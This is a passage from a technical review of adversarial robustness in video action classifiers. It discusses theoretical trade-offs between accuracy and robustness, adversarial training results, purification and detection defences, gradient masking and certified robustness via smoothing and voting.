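A better experiment could follow the design of the deepfake study. Researchers could train action classifiers on three collections of clips: two separate halves of Kinetics-400 and a set showing the same actions from another source. On each collection, they could train three network designs, with and without pretraining on photographs, from four random starts each, for a total of 72 networks. A few extra networks trained on shuffled labels would serve as a control, because they could learn general visual features but not which patterns predict which action.

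Every network should first receive the same frames, so that differences in sampling can't hide a shared weakness. A second run with each network's usual sampling rule would show how much sampling reduces transfer. The attacks should be targeted and tested at several limits on perturbation size. The researchers should then subtract from the success rate the rate at which random noise of the same size produces the target label.

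Predictive patterns in the data would be the main cause if attacks transferred well between different designs trained on separate halves of Kinetics-400, but much less well from the networks trained on shuffled labels. The design would be the main cause if attacks transferred only between networks of the same design, regardless of their training clips. Much of the weakness would come from each network's particular weights if attacks often failed to transfer between two networks that differed only in their random start.

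## Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

Video classifiers seem to be vulnerable partly because they rely on fragile patterns that help them label natural data. A classifier that ignored those patterns would resist more attacks, but it might label fewer unaltered videos correctly. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or whether classifiers that are both accurate and robust exist but are hard to find. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematical models and still images.

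### A task on which the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the goals can conflict. Their task resembles the earlier example of background brightness and a faint pattern. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
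- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all d gives the right label more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. With 150,528 weak features, one for each value in a colour frame, η can be as small as 0.0077. An attacker who shifts every feature by 2η, or about 0.015, can move the weak features' mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives them the same distribution as the other label's weak features. The same shift hardly affects the reliable feature, because its value is always 1 or −1.

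The theorem states that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ/(1 − p).

Suppose that p is 0.95. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose reliable feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Its clean error is then

0.95a + 0.05b.

When the attacker alters an input whose reliable feature is right, the result looks just like an unaltered input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier can label the altered input correctly only by giving an answer that would be an error on the unaltered one, which it does at rate b. By the same reasoning, it is right at rate a on altered inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

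0.95b + 0.05a.

If a classifier has 99% clean accuracy, its b is at most 0.2, and it reaches 0.2 only when a is zero. Its robust accuracy is then at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has a = 0 and b = 1, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%. Giving up four points of clean accuracy can therefore raise robust accuracy by 76 points.

More training data would not remove the conflict, because the theorem holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the task. But it applies only if the reliable feature is wrong for some inputs, which only the weak features can classify correctly. The equivalent for video would be clips of high jumps that nobody could recognise without patterns that a change of a few brightness levels can reverse. Such clips may exist, but people recognise most actions without relying on such patterns.

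Tsipras and colleagues also found a conflict between accuracy and robustness in practice. An ordinarily trained network labelled 92.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Adversarial training against changes of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels lowered this to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. These drops in accuracy fit the theorem, but they could also come from a training method that uses data inefficiently.

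### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

A classifier's natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that it gets wrong. Its boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary, where its label changes, for an allowed alteration to push them across. In VCR-Bench, for example, UniFormerV2 had a natural error of 13.3% and a measured boundary error of 59.7%, for a total robust error of 73.0%, so most of its errors under attack were on videos it had originally labelled correctly.

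The split leads to a training method called TRADES. Its loss has one term for the difference between the network's output and the correct label, and another for the largest difference an attack can cause between the outputs for the original and altered inputs. The setting 1/λ controls the weight of the second term. The table gives the errors of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in percent, calculated from the published accuracies. The attacks can change the inputs by up to 8 brightness levels.

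| Weight 1/λ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 42.3 | 55.3 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

Increasing the weight halved the boundary error but doubled the natural error. On handwritten digits, the same change raised the natural error by only 0.25 points, so the increase in natural error depends heavily on the task.

Both errors in the equation could in principle be zero, so the equation alone does not imply a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they can't both be zero. They divide a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that gets every point right has a robust error of 100%, because a step of ε can always reach the next stripe. One that gives every point the same label has a robust error of 50%. But the attack in this example moves the input to a point where the other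 label is correct, and the definition of an adversarial example used for video excludes such changes.

### When the classes are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured whether images with different labels are close enough for an attack to confuse them. It defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, the same measure usually used to limit attacks. The table gives the smallest distances between images of different classes, converted here to brightness levels and excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images.

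| Collection | Usual attack limit | Two training images | Test image and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 26 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

All of these distances are more than twice the attack limit, so no allowed attack can turn two images from different classes into the same picture.

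Separation between classes makes a robust classifier possible, as in the later theorem of Pal and colleagues. If every class is at least 2r from every other, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and stays accurate under any change smaller than r, because the altered input is still closer to its own class than to the others. This result doesn't apply to Tsipras's task because its classes overlap.

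This proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to learn one. The classifier needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including images that nobody has taken yet, and a training set contains only a sample of these. The measured distances also come from samples, so closer pairs may exist. This kind of separation is weak, because two images count as 54 levels apart even if they differ by that much at only one of 3,072 values.

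If accuracy and robustness are compatible on these images, something else must explain why robust networks lose accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to poor generalisation, meaning that what a network learns on the training images carries over badly to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With one setting of the TRADES weight, this raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both improved together, the two goals could not have been in direct conflict at that point. However, the attack used only ten steps, so a stronger one might lower the robust figures.

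*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the data. Its model generates each input's many pixel values from a few hidden numbers. If every hidden number strongly affects many pixels, a small change to the pixels corresponds to a tiny change in the hidden numbers. The most accurate classifier then also becomes the most robust as the number of pixels grows. The paper cites estimates that handwritten digits vary along about 14 dimensions instead of 784, and CIFAR-10 photographs along about 35 instead of 3,072. But other classifiers in the same model remain less accurate on attacked inputs than on clean ones, so structured data do not guarantee that training will find the robust classifier.

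### Do small alterations fool people?

Human vision is the usual evidence that one system can be both accurate and robust. The argument is partly circular, because an adversarial example is defined as an input altered in a way that wouldn't change the label a person gives it. Experiments can test whether such alterations influence people at all.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that alterations that fooled image networks also influenced the choices of people who saw the pictures briefly. They altered photographs to fool ten networks, each fitted with a layer that imitates the blur of the human eye. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the usual limit. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns,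 and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the same alteration upside down, so that it was equally strong but no longer lined up with the picture.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a brief-viewing experiment of the same design. The alterations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval), a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they made errors on 13.5% of altered pictures and 8.9% of controls, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The researchers accept that such large alterations may simply have hidden useful details.

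They therefore ran three more experiments with changes of only 2 to 16 levels and no time limit, each with almost 400 participants. People saw two nearly identical versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the researchers altered the picture towards two classes that it did not show. People chose the same version as the networks 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the alteration.

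Evidence from more conspicuous images is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably predict the labels machines give to a wide range of fooling images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and machines varied greatly across people and images, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answer choices people saw.

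The small biases suggest that some alterations contain faint evidence for the wrong label that people can also detect, which fits the explanation from predictive features. But people with enough time still labelled most of the heavily altered pictures correctly, while much smaller changes can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The comparison favours people in one respect, because the researchers computed the alterations against networks and hoped they would transfer to people. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, but a white-box attack on human vision might do more damage.

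### The cost in data

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why researchers have not found robust classifiers: none may exist, learning one may need too much data, learning one may need too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that on one task, robustness needs far more data than accuracy does. The task's two classes are bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, centred on the points θ and −θ. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, and the noise in each coordinate is proportional to d^(1/4), so when d is large, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal.

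One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the classifier's weights. When the classifier scores a new input, the signals from all d values add up while the noise mostly cancels.

An attacker can exploit the noise left in the weights. Ignoring constant factors, a typical weight has size d^(1/4), so changing every value by ε shifts the score by about ε · d^(1/4) per value, compared with evidence of about 1 per value for the right label. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. The attack therefore fails only when ε · d^(1/4)/√n is below about 1, which requires

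n ≳ ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can succeed with far fewer examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a fixed ε, the number of examples grows with √d, which is about 2,195 for a 32-frame clip. This figure indicates the scale of the extra data needed in the model, not how many videos a real classifier needs.

The number of extra examples needed for robust learning also depends on the data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1, and robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning if the classifier first rounds each value to the nearer of the two. Handwritten digits resemble this model because they are mostly black and white. Video frames contain many intermediate brightness levels, so this rounding would destroy much of the picture.

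### The cost in computation

Bubeck and colleagues argue that a lack of data is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose a learner has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The learner can test every candidate against attacks on the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 2^d candidates need only about d examples, apart from constant factors. But testing 2^d candidates would take impossibly long once d reaches a few hundred.

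A cleverer algorithm might avoid testing them all, so the researchers constructed a task on which no algorithm in a large family can learn a robust classifier efficiently. These algorithms learn only from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent does. The data for both classes look like ordinary bell-shaped noise in most directions. The classes are far apart in a few hidden directions, but their averages, variances and many higher-order statistics there match those of the noise. To learn a robust classifier, an algorithm in this family needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d. Yet a simple linear rule for classifying unaltered inputs can be learned quickly. A robust classifier also exists, and a learner with unlimited computing time could find it from a moderate number of examples.

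A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), extended the result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard assumption in cryptography. In its task, the robust classifier withstands changes about as large as the inputs themselves but is still infeasible to learn.

These tasks prove that learning a robust classifier can be much harder than learning an accurate one. They don't show that this is true for natural video, because the researchers designed them to hide the robust evidence. The evidence that people use to recognise a high jump isn't hidden this way, so the last possibility, that better algorithms could succeed, remains open.

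### The cost in network size

The third proposed cost is the number of parameters, or weights, in the network. It comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. A small L implies robustness if the right label has a clear lead. Suppose that a network with P parameters learns from n examples of d values each, and fits the labels so closely that it has memorised some of their random errors. Apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits, the law states that

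L ≳ √(nd/P).

Keeping L at a fixed, moderate size therefore needs about n × d parameters, while fitting the labels without regard to smoothness needs only about n.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, which makes a smooth function nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional space. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) noticeably different functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them matches the labels, P must be at least about nd/L².

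Consider a video classifier trained on 240,000 clips, each with 32 colour frames of 224 × 224 pixels. Each clip has about 4.8 million values, so n × d is

240,000 × 4,816,896 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹²,

or about a trillion parameters. For a network with 100 million parameters, √(nd/P) is about 108, so by this count it would have to be about a hundred times steeper somewhere than a trillion-parameter network could be.

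The raw number of values in a clip almost certainly overstates how many parameters a robust classifier needs. Neighbouring pixels and frames are so alike that a clip varies in far fewer independent ways than it has values. Bubeck and Sellke therefore hope that the law still holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of d, but they call their application to real data highly speculative.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its predicted parameter count with earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues on 60,000 handwritten digits. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, a robust model should need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The predicted range is too high for the jump but includes the 3 million figure, while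 the classical rule of one parameter per example gives only 60,000.

For ImageNet, they guess that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values and arrive at 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of 2021. But they also cite an estimate of only about 40 for the effective dimension, which would give about 560 million parameters. For the 240,000 video clips, the one-hundredth guess gives about 12 billion parameters, and an effective dimension of 40 gives about 10 million. Without a good estimate of the effective dimension of video, we can't use the law to tell whether current classifiers are too small.

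The law also depends on the data being concentrated. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to n, without the factor d, may be enough for general data. A survey of this research in *Does Order Matter* (2026) includes a lower bound on L that grows only as n^(1/d). This is 1.000003 for the clips above, so the bound puts almost no constraint on video classifiers. But *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the original law to less concentrated data, functions with several outputs and examples that are not independent. The last two extensions make the law fit video classifiers better, because these can have many labels and may be trained on clips from the same recording.

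Even where the law holds, size is necessary but not sufficient for smoothness, because training might still make a large network steep. A network can also have a high L because it is steep somewhere far from any natural video, where the steepness does not help an attacker.

### Progress on still images

Better methods have made classifiers of photographs much more robust with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the two goals conflict less sharply there than in Tsipras's task. The longest record of attempts is on CIFAR-10. For changes of up to 8 brightness levels, Zhang and colleagues reported 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES. By 2022, the best network trained without additional data had reached 85% clean and 60% robust accuracy, according to Javanmard and Mehrabi. Compared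 with the result for Mądry's method, robust accuracy had risen by 13 points and clean accuracy had fallen by about two. The 2026 comparison by Salvatore and colleagues includes a CIFAR-10 network with 71% robust accuracy, which may not be the current record.

These figures are only roughly comparable because the networks and attacks differ, but the early methods were clearly not at a fundamental limit. Larger networks may have contributed to the improvement. Bubeck and Sellke cite several studies in which increasing a network's size improved robustness more than it usually improves clean accuracy. However, the best robust network in 2022 had a clean accuracy of 85%, still 10 points below that of the best ordinary networks. Results up to then do not show how much of that gap more data, larger networks or better training could close.

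## Does training on attacks remove the weakness?

Much of the progress in defending photo classifiers came from adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs altered to raise its error. Researchers have also tried it on video classifiers, where it makes them much harder to fool with the kind of alteration they trained on. However, it usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered videos, always takes extra computing time, and can leave them open to other kinds of attack.

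### The attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on natural inputs. Adversarial training replaces each loss with the largest loss that an allowed alteration can cause:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ max over δ in Δ of J(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ)

Researchers call this a min-max problem because it puts the attacker's maximisation inside the trainer's minimisation. For each batch of clips, the training program does the following:

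1. It attacks the clips using the network's current weights, usually with the iterated gradient method.
2. It keeps the original labels, because the alterations are too small to change what the clips show.
3. It computes the loss on the altered clips and adjusts the weights to reduce it.
4. It discards the alterations, since they may no longer fool the updated network, and moves on to the next batch.

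Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The attack only estimates it, and the estimate can be too low but never too high. Training therefore does not correct errors that the attack misses.

An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An adversarial update that uses a ten-step attack adds ten more of each, so it takes roughly eleven times as much computation. For a video network that processes a clip's 32 frames separately, one adversarial update on the clip takes about as much computation as 352 ordinary updates on a single frame.

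The set Δ determines what the network learns to resist, because losses outside it never enter the formula. Consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the values in 32 frames, and let aₜ be the total size of the weights on frame t. Changing every value by up to 8 brightness levels can lower the right label's lead by at most

8(a₁ + … + a₃₂),

while replacing frame t can lower it by up to 255aₜ. The first quantity depends only on the total weight. Small noise is therefore equally dangerous to a classifier that spreads its weight evenly and one that puts it all on a single frame, but replacing that frame does up to 32 times as much damage to the second classifier. Training on small noise gives the network no reason to spread its weight.

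### What it achieves on video

In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) pretrained a 3D convolutional network on more than 650,000 videos, then trained it on UCF-101 in several ways and attacked each version. The table gives accuracy in percent for different limits on the change in brightness levels.

| Training | Clean | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels |
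|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Limit 8, strongest attack | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| Limit 8, attack steps too small | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 |
| Limit 8, attack steps too large | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 |
| Limit rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Limit falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 |

The strength of an attack depends on how far it moves each pixel value per step. When an attack could change each value by at most ε levels, Kinfu and Vidal found that the most damaging step was about 0.2(ε + 1), or 1.8 levels when ε is 8. Training against attacks with this step size worked worse than training against weaker ones, although under the min-max formula, training should use the strongest attack available.

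The best schedule started with easy attacks and gradually made them harder. It raised robust accuracy at 8 levels from 2.4% to only 29.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 31 points. As training went on, accuracy on the training clips increasingly exceeded accuracy on new ones.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, April 2025) presents a faster method that uses a single attack step per update. Single-step training can fail badly, producing a network that resists one-step attacks but few others. To prevent this, the method blurs each clip to separate its coarse content from its fine detail, shifts the detail by several frames and adds it back. The detail then no longer matches the coarse content, which discourages the network from relying on it. An extra loss term penalises the network if it responds differently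 to mildly and strongly altered versions of the same clip.

Training used a limit of 8 levels, and testing used limits of 10 to 16. The table gives accuracy on UCF-101 in percent. AutoAttack is the set of strong attacks mentioned earlier.

| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack, 10 levels | AutoAttack, 16 levels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 51.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | not given |
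| 3D ResNet-18, multi-step | 42.5 | 30.4 | 24.5 | 102 |
| 3D ResNet-18, fast method | 44.5 | 35.7 | 31.3 | 40 |
| Video Swin Transformer, ordinary | 59.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 | not given |
| Video Swin Transformer, multi-step | 40.2 | 27.1 | 22.1 | 372 |
| Video Swin Transformer, fast method | 61.7 | 46.2 | 37.3 | 115 |

On HMDB-51, the fast method trained the ResNet-18 in 24 minutes, while multi-step training took 61. The network trained with the fast method reached 36.9% clean accuracy and 29.2% under AutoAttack at 10 levels, compared with 15.7% and 11.8% after multi-step training.

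The fast method therefore beats multi-step training on speed and on both kinds of accuracy. The fast-trained transformer even beat the ordinary one on unaltered clips, perhaps because shifting the detail gave it more varied training examples. But the ordinary networks labelled only 51% to 60% of unaltered UCF-101 clips correctly, compared with 92.3% for Kinfu and Vidal's pretrained network, so we can't tell from these experiments how much accuracy a state-of-the-art classifier would lose.

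Some of the other figures look wrong. On HMDB-51, the multi-step ResNet-18 correctly labelled 15.7% of unaltered clips but 26.4% of clips altered by a gradient attack. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so either the two tests differed in some other way or the attack made the classifier more accurate. The AutoAttack figures above do not have this problem.

### Attacks left out of training

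Robustness may not carry over even to a stronger version of the same attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on greyscale pictures of clothing, using attacks that could change brightness by up to about 26 levels. The network was 73.0% accurate under attacks within that limit, but only 8.4% accurate when the limit doubled. A second network, trained at the doubled limit, was 68.2% accurate at that limit.

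Changing the kind of attack can do as much damage. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, tested four white-box attacks on 40-frame UCF-101 videos with frames of 112 × 112 pixels:

- small noise, which changes every value by at most 4 levels;
- a 30 × 30 pixel rectangle in each frame, with any content;
- a border ten pixels wide, with any content;
- 100 scattered pixels per frame, of any brightness.

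Each row of the table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a network trained in a different way. The last column gives the percentage of videos that the network labelled correctly both unaltered and under all four attacks.

| Trained on | Clean | Small noise | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Small noise | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
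| Rectangles | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Borders | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 2.1 |
| Noise and rectangles, shared layers | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| Noise and rectangles, separate layers | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |

Training on small noise helped greatly against scattered pixels but not at all against borders. Training on rectangles helped against borders, but training on borders hardly helped against rectangles, so even when two attacks are similar, training on one may protect against the other but not vice versa.

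The last row shows Lo and Patel's own method. Networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal values to a standard range, and different attacks shift those values in different ways. The method keeps one set of these layers for clean videos, one for noise and one for rectangles, and a small extra network selects which set to use. This doubled the share of videos classified correctly under every attack, from 17.3% to 34.8%. On HMDB-51, the share was only 5.0%.

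Kinfu and Vidal trained on several types of attack, but not on flicker attacks. On 100 videos, accuracy under the attacks used in training rose from 0–7% to 67–80%. Accuracy under flicker attacks rose less, from 42.3% to 53.1%.

Wang and colleagues report broader protection. Their multi-step ResNet-18, trained only on small noise, reached 24.4% accuracy under altered borders, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary network, and 35.4% under rectangles, compared with 15.3%. Their attacks may have been weaker than Lo and Patel's, whose rectangles reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.5%, but the networks also differ.

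Whether training on small noise protects against altered frames depends on how much the frames change. Changing one frame slightly and leaving the rest alone is a small change to the clip, so it already belongs to Δ. Consistent with this, training on small noise raised the same ResNet-18's accuracy from 12.5% to 35.8% under an attack that alters the most influential frames first, and from 1.7% to 29.6% under the sparse attack from 2018. A frame with entirely new content is outside Δ, and the rectangle and border results give little reason to expect protection against it.

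None of these three video studies tested inserted frames. Robust training would probably not have helped Google's service in 2017, because its network recognised the inserted photographs correctly.

### Cleaning the clip first

A defender can instead try to remove the alteration before classification, which avoids retraining the classifier. In tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, simple transformations did little against the gradient attacks. *VideoPure* uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic video. The method aims to partly obscure the clip and any alteration with noise, then have the model rebuild a clean version.

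*VideoPure* first compresses the clip and converts it towards noise in six steps. An exactly reversible conversion would preserve the scene but also restore the attack, so *VideoPure* predicts the noise for the first frame and uses it for every frame. This preserves the scene but loses fine detail. While rebuilding the clip, it pushes each intermediate version away from the input to remove the alteration, and keeps neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion. The classifier then labels seven rebuilt versions, and the most common label is used as the result.

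The tests used a limit of 4 levels and about 100 videos from each of two datasets, all of which the undefended classifiers had labelled correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent for one classifier on UCF-101. TT is an attack designed for video that combines gradients from several versions of the clip.

| Defence | Clean | Gradient attack, ignores defence | Gradient attack, adaptive | TT, ignores defence | TT, adaptive |
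|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.9 | – | 11.8 | – |
| Frame shuffling | 95 | 84.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| Earlier diffusion method | 94 | 88.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 62.4 |
| *VideoPure* | 96 | 94.1 | 100 | 55.4 | 80.2 |

Frame shuffling is a much weaker defence than it first appears, because accuracy falls from 84.1% to 12.9% when the attack takes it into account. The *VideoPure* row shows the opposite pattern, which is just as worrying. The adaptive attacks did less damage than attacks that ignored the defence, and one left accuracy at 100%, above the 96% accuracy on unaltered videos. An attacker who knows about a defence can still run the attack that ignores it, so the extra knowledge can't make him weaker, and the adaptive attacks must have missed alterations that work.

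*VideoPure* averages 85.9% accuracy over six attacks on this classifier, but its accuracy falls to 55.4% under the strongest. Across two classifiers and two datasets, its accuracy under the strongest attack in each case is between 55% and 66%, compared with 40% to 54% for the earlier diffusion method. *VideoPure* may well be the better of the two, but these figures are upper limits on its robustness, and the odd results suggest that the true values are lower.

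### When gradients mislead

A gradient attack works only if the gradient points towards an error. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the error. Random choices, steps with no usable gradient and very long chains of computation can all have this effect. The voting in *VideoPure* is meant to have it too, by trapping the attacker's search in a poor solution. This could block a particular attack in practice, but it does not show that the classifier makes no errors on nearby inputs.

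Kinfu and Vidal got their highest figures by training a second network to clean each video before classification. They reported 81.1% accuracy on clean videos and 63.8% under attack at 8 levels, more than twice their best result from adversarial training alone. But they note that the cleaning network "is not being attacked" in these tests, so the figures measure accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know that network exists.

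Lo and Patel ran several checks for misleading gradients. If the gradients are reliable, repeated attack steps should do more damage than a single step, white-box attacks should do more than black-box ones, and allowing larger changes to the video should always lower accuracy, down to zero when there is no limit. Their method passed all three checks. They also attacked the auxiliary network that chooses the layers, but this was less effective than attacking the classifier alone. Passing these checks makes misleading gradients less likely, but it can't rule out a better attack.

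One of Wang and colleagues' results looks less reliable by the same standard. For a variant of ResNet-18 trained with the fast method, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 39.2% to 37.6% as the limit rose from 10 levels to 16. The network may be that stable, but such a small drop can also mean that the attack failed to find inputs that would fool it.

Durgule concludes that smooth, similar-looking loss curves during an attack do not indicate similar robustness. He recorded every step of a 20-step attack on the two adversarially trained networks. Their average losses at the end were similar, 0.39 and 0.44, but their accuracies at the doubled limit differed by 60 points.

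The comparison is weaker than it seems, because he recorded the losses at the smaller limit, where the two networks have similar accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%). It shows that a test at one limit is a poor guide to results at another, but it doesn't show that the loss is a poor guide at the limit where it was measured. The gradients support his caution better. After the first step, the gradient's direction stayed much steadier in the network trained at the smaller limit than in the more robust network, so steady gradients are not a sign of robustness either. All of these results come from one small network design and one set of simple pictures.

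### Checking frames against one another

Some defences try only to detect an attack. Neighbouring frames in a natural video usually agree, so a frame that does not fit the motion around it is suspicious. According to Lo and Patel, AdvIT was among the first systems to detect altered frames this way. A later system also rebuilds suspicious frames from clean neighbours, but its developers tested it only against black-box attacks. Rebuilding is also impossible when an attack alters every frame, because no clean neighbours remain.

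*PAT* (2021) describes a detector that needs no prior knowledge of the alterations. It reports an AUC of 94.2% on a mixture of clean videos, videos with a few altered frames and videos altered throughout. In other words, the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked video a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 94.2% of the time. That may not be enough when attacks are rare. If one upload in 10,000 were an attack and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean videos, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack.

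### Guarantees that do not depend on an attack

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the label of a particular input. It avoids the problem of weak attacks altogether. The main method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small alteration barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a few of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, with p above one-half, the label cannot change for any alteration of total length up to

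R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, as before. Since p comes from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

In *Smooth-Reduce*, Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) applied smoothing to a 3D network on UCF-101. They classified noisy copies of overlapping stretches of 64 or 128 frames and combined the results, which certified more videos than ordinary smoothing did. But noise often caused "catastrophic decreases in accuracy", and memory limits restricted them to 1,000 noisy copies per video, compared with 100,000 for images.

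Even if all 1,000 copies agree, R is only about 2.3σ at their confidence level. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one of their settings for images, R is about 0.57. That allows a change of about 0.2 brightness levels per value if the change is spread over a clip of 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, or about 0.75 levels if it is concentrated in one frame. A change of 8 levels throughout the clip is more than 40 times larger than the certificate covers.

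The certificates may also overstate the classifier's robustness. The algorithm adds fresh noise to each stretch of video, but a change to one frame appears in every stretch that contains it. The limit in the standard theorem therefore applies to the combined change across all the stretches, which can be larger than the change to the video itself. Joshi and colleagues did not test their certificates against adaptive attacks.

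A guarantee against attacks that alter a few frames would have to cover every possible change to those frames, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a guarantee for a video classifier. *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* proves that its random sampling is very unlikely to miss a recurring sequence of frames, but the proof covers only which frames the network receives, not the label it assigns.

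In principle, voting can guarantee that a label survives a limited number of altered frames. Suppose a system cuts a video into ten non-overlapping clips, classifies each separately and takes a majority vote. If nine clips vote for the right label and one for a rival, altering three frames can change at most three votes, so the right label still wins by at least six to four. In general, the label survives k altered frames if its lead is more than 2k votes. Inserted frames are harder to guard against, because each one shifts the later frames and can change the contents of several clips.

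The limitation is that each clip must be recognisable by itself. When Joshi and colleagues made predictions from single short clips, accuracy fell sharply.
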